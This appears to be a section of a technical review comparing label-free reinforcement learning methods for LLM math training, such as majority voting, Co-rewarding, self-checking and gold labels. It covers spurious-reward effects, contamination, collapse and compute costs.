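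The choice of checkpoint can also determine which method scores better. Testing each method at its best checkpoint hides collapse, while testing only the last checkpoint can make a method that worked well for most of the run look worthless. Reporting both scores avoids the problem.

Results from one model family may not carry over to another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained four models by majority vote on DAPO. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. But for a 1.5B Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, more than 80 percent of the rewards were correct throughout.

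### Improvement under random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate when trained on random or incorrect rewards. The same rewards often did little for other model families. This finding casts doubt on some of the early evidence for majority voting, because Zuo and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues both relied heavily on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

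It is not obvious how a model could learn anything from a random reward. Suppose we reward each of eight rollouts by coin toss. All eight tosses match less than 1 percent of the time, so nearly every question produces an update. But the rewards don't depend on the responses, so each rollout's advantage is zero on average and the updates should cancel.

Clipping can upset this balance. With a limit of 20 percent, GRPO stops lowering the probability of a token that starts at 90 percent once it reaches 72 percent, but never stops raising it, because the upper limit would be 108 percent. A token that starts at 10 percent is limited in both directions, at 8 and 12 percent. Random rewards can therefore push a policy towards what it already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a similar account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy.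 The training questions in that study do not appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math, though this doesn't rule out leaked test questions.

Other researchers suspect that the models remember the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to contaminated data, meaning test questions that a model saw in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. That partly assumes the conclusion, because a model can also start getting a question right once it has learned to finish its answer. Memorisation is compatible with the explanation that training makes the model more confident, since a more confident model will also give a memorised answer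 more often.

A random reward mainly tests the gain over the untrained model. It is a weaker test of the difference between two label-free methods, because both would benefit from the same effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report a random-reward run, but the advantage of cross-labelling over majority voting on MATH-500 was larger for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than for any of their five Qwen models, which a peculiarity of Qwen can't explain.

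*Reasoning or Memorization?* defines three uninformative or misleading rewards: a coin toss, a reward for every wrong answer, and a reward for matching a wrong majority answer. The third is the most useful control for a second view, because it keeps the voting and removes only the correct labels. Another option is to shuffle the rewards from the actual run among the rollouts for each question. This keeps the number of rewarded rollouts the same, but the reward no longer depends on the answer.

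One experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* comes close to the third control. The researchers chose 32 DAPO problems for which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's most common answer was nearly always wrong and received more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 training steps, none of the labels were right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. In another test, they trained the model on single problems whose best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

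Benchmark scores can rise even when every label is wrong. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues propose evaluating feedback quality separately from the policy's ability. For a second view, this means reporting label accuracy throughout the run as well as benchmark scores.

### Co-rewarding against gold labels

Zhang and colleagues write that Co-rewarding matches or surpasses training with gold labels in several cases. Their main example is Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K after training on DAPO-14k. The last two columns of the table give each method's gain over the untrained model as a share of the gain from gold labels.

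| Benchmark | Untrained | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-II | Gold labels | Majority vote's share | Co-rewarding-II's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.8 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 87.2 | 108% | 111% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 86.6 | 44% | 58% |
| AMC | 20.9 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 71% | 82% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.8 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 24.6 | 36% | 60% |

The untrained model solves 72 percent of MATH-500 but only 28 percent of GSM8K, whose problems are much easier, so the low GSM8K score presumably reflects how the model formats or ends its answers. Rewarding low entropy, without any labels, raises that score to 81 percent. The GSM8K result is therefore weak support for the claim that the second view produced the gain.

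On the other three benchmarks, Co-rewarding-II recovers more of the gain than majority voting but remains 6 to 8 points behind gold labels.

The claim is closer to the truth for models trained on the easier MATH collection. Across six models, the average score on MATH-500 is 69.6 percent with Co-rewarding-I and 69.9 with gold labels. But majority voting reaches 68.0 on that benchmark, so better labels could add little. Gold labels still lead by 2.8 points on AMC and 1.5 on AIME 2024.

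Qwen3-8B-Base learned much more from hard questions when it had correct answers to them. With gold labels, switching its training set from MATH to the harder DAPO-14k raised its MATH-500 score from 82.6 to 86.6 percent and its AIME 2024 score from 17.2 to 24.6 percent. With Co-rewarding-II, the same switch barely changed the MATH-500 score (80.8 and 80.6 percent) and raised the AIME 2024 score only from 14.5 to 16.4 percent.

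### Training on the test questions

When a method such as TTRL trains on the benchmark questions, the result shows how well the model can do on questions it has already practised. That is useful to someone with a fixed set of questions to answer, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at mathematics in general. A fair test of general improvement uses questions of the same kind that were held out of training.

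Training on a benchmark is also a poor test of stability, because benchmarks are small. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* used majority voting to train for 600 steps on DAPO subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. By the end, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour.

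Training on a small set of problems can still improve a model's accuracy on problems outside that set. When the researchers trained the model on 40 AMC problems, its accuracy also rose on AIME 2024, which was held out of training.

### Results from other researchers

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct outside test in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k and used Co-rewarding-III as a baseline. In their method, the policy checks its own answers. When fewer than 40 percent of rollouts agree, the policy substitutes each candidate answer back into the problem, and the label must pass more than half of these checks. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The second number in each cell is the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

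| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 / 63.3 | 31.1 / 66.1 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 32.7 / 51.3 | 38.2 / 59.5 |
| Co-rewarding-III | 37.8 / 54.3 | 41.7 / 59.1 |
| Self-checking method | 42.5 / 70.0 | 44.4 / 72.5 |
| Gold labels | 45.6 / 70.2 | 50.6 / 74.2 |

Co-rewarding-III scores within 2 points of Zhang and colleagues' published results on each of MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, which is good evidence that the method works as they described. It beats majority voting on single answers by 5.1 and 3.5 points, and falls short of gold labels by 7.8 and 8.9.

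With 16 attempts, however, models trained with Co-rewarding-III solve fewer problems than they did before training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop with Co-rewarding-I when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AMC problems themselves. On single answers, the model was slightly more accurate than one trained with majority voting. But in 64 attempts it solved 61 of the 83 problems at least once, compared with 71 for the majority-voting model and 63 for the model before training. Much of the gain seems to come from the model choosing more reliably among answers it could already produce.

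Li and colleagues also claim that their method surpasses training on gold labels, after an extra phase of training aimed at single answers. The gold-label scores in that comparison are the same as before, so the gold-label model apparently had no such phase. The comparison also covers only three of the six benchmarks. A fair test would give both models the extra training.

Earlier comparisons by other groups mostly used Co-rewarding-I, and their results depend on the training questions.

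| Comparison | Version | Training questions | Result against majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | III | DAPO-14k | +5.1 and +3.5 points |
| Du and colleagues (*Dual Consensus*) | I | DAPO-14k | Equal for Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Chen and colleagues (*JURY-RL*) | I | MATH | +2.1, −0.4 and −0.1 points |
| *Self-Harmony* | I | The benchmarks | Better in 13 settings, worse in 16 |
| *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* | I | The benchmarks | Better in 2 settings, worse in 23 |

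Exchanging labels between wordings does worst on small benchmarks, where collapse is only a minor problem for majority voting. The version with a teacher copy has the only clear success, on a large, hard collection.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another loss for Co-rewarding-I, which averages 2.0 points less than TTRL with Qwen3-1.7B and 5.7 points less with Qwen3-8B. The second gap comes mostly from AIME 2024, where Co-rewarding-I scores 28.4 percent and TTRL scores 47.1 percent, though Co-rewarding-I leads by 2.8 points on AMC. The AIME gap could be explained by TTRL having trained on the AIME questions when Co-rewarding-I had not, so the result is only meaningful if both trained on the same questions.

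The models in these studies are all small. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Yuan and colleagues with 7 to 9 billion, and Li and colleagues with 0.6 to 8 billion. Li and colleagues write that their gains grow with model size, but their average lead over majority voting on single answers shrinks from 9.8 points at 4 billion parameters to 6.2 at 8 billion. These results don't show how the methods would behave at the scale of the leading models.

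### What each scheme costs

The table uses the published settings. Rollouts that only vote cost less than rollouts the policy trains on, because they need no gradient.

| Scheme | Rollouts per question (used for training) | Models | Other work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, as in *Co-rewarding* | 8 (8) | Policy | None |
| Majority vote, as in TTRL | 64 (32) | Policy | None |
| Co-rewarding-I | 16 (16) | Policy, and a rewriter before training | One rewrite, used on every pass |
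| Self-Harmony | 32 (32) | Policy | Rewriting within 16 of the rollouts |
| Co-rewarding-II | 16 (8) | Policy and teacher copy | None |
| Co-rewarding-III | 32 (16) | Policy and teacher copy, and a rewriter before training | One rewrite, used on every pass |
| RLCCF | 64 (64) | Four policies | None |
| T³RL | 64 (32) | Policy and a small coding model | 64 programs to write and run |
| JURY-RL | 8 (8) | Policy, and models that translate and prove | One formal statement and a proof search |
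| Self-checking, as in Li and colleagues | 64 (32) | Policy | Up to 40 checks |

Rewriting the questions adds little computation. A training run on MATH uses each question about three times, with 16 rollouts each time, so Co-rewarding-I needs one rewritten question for roughly every 50 rollouts. The teacher copy also serves as the reference model, so its weights take no extra memory, but it has to generate responses as well as compute their probabilities.

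Running 64 programs takes about three seconds one after another, and less in parallel, so most of the extra time T³RL takes is spent writing them. RLCCF needs the most memory, though its 64 rollouts train four models at once.

### Choosing a scheme

Majority voting is a reasonable default for a small, fixed set of questions. Self-Harmony is worth the extra wording it needs if the questions can be reworded safely. The self-distillation method of Gkountouras and colleagues is a faster alternative. There is little reason to exchange labels between wordings for a set like this.

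A long training run on a large, hard set of questions needs labels that lag behind the policy, so Co-rewarding-II is the better starting point. Adding reworded versions is worthwhile only if the questions can be reworded in varied ways.

Programs work well for problems with a lot of calculation and for logic puzzles whose sentences translate directly into constraints. Another model is a good source of labels if a test on labelled questions shows that it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the model being trained, or if it is stronger and the developer only wants a better small model.

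Single-answer accuracy is the wrong thing to optimise if the trained model will later make many attempts at each problem or go on to further reinforcement learning. In Li and colleagues' comparison, their self-checking method was the only label-free one that solved more problems in 16 attempts than the untrained model did.

A short pilot can help with choosing the model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained seven models by majority vote, using very small mini-batches to bring on collapse sooner, and recorded the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards were correct, which ranged from 14 to 195. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training with gold labels, and the pilots used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. The paper describes the pilot as needing no gold labels, but counting the correct rewards requires knowing the right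 answers. A few hundred labelled problems would be enough, and the same problems can later be used to decide when to stop the full run.
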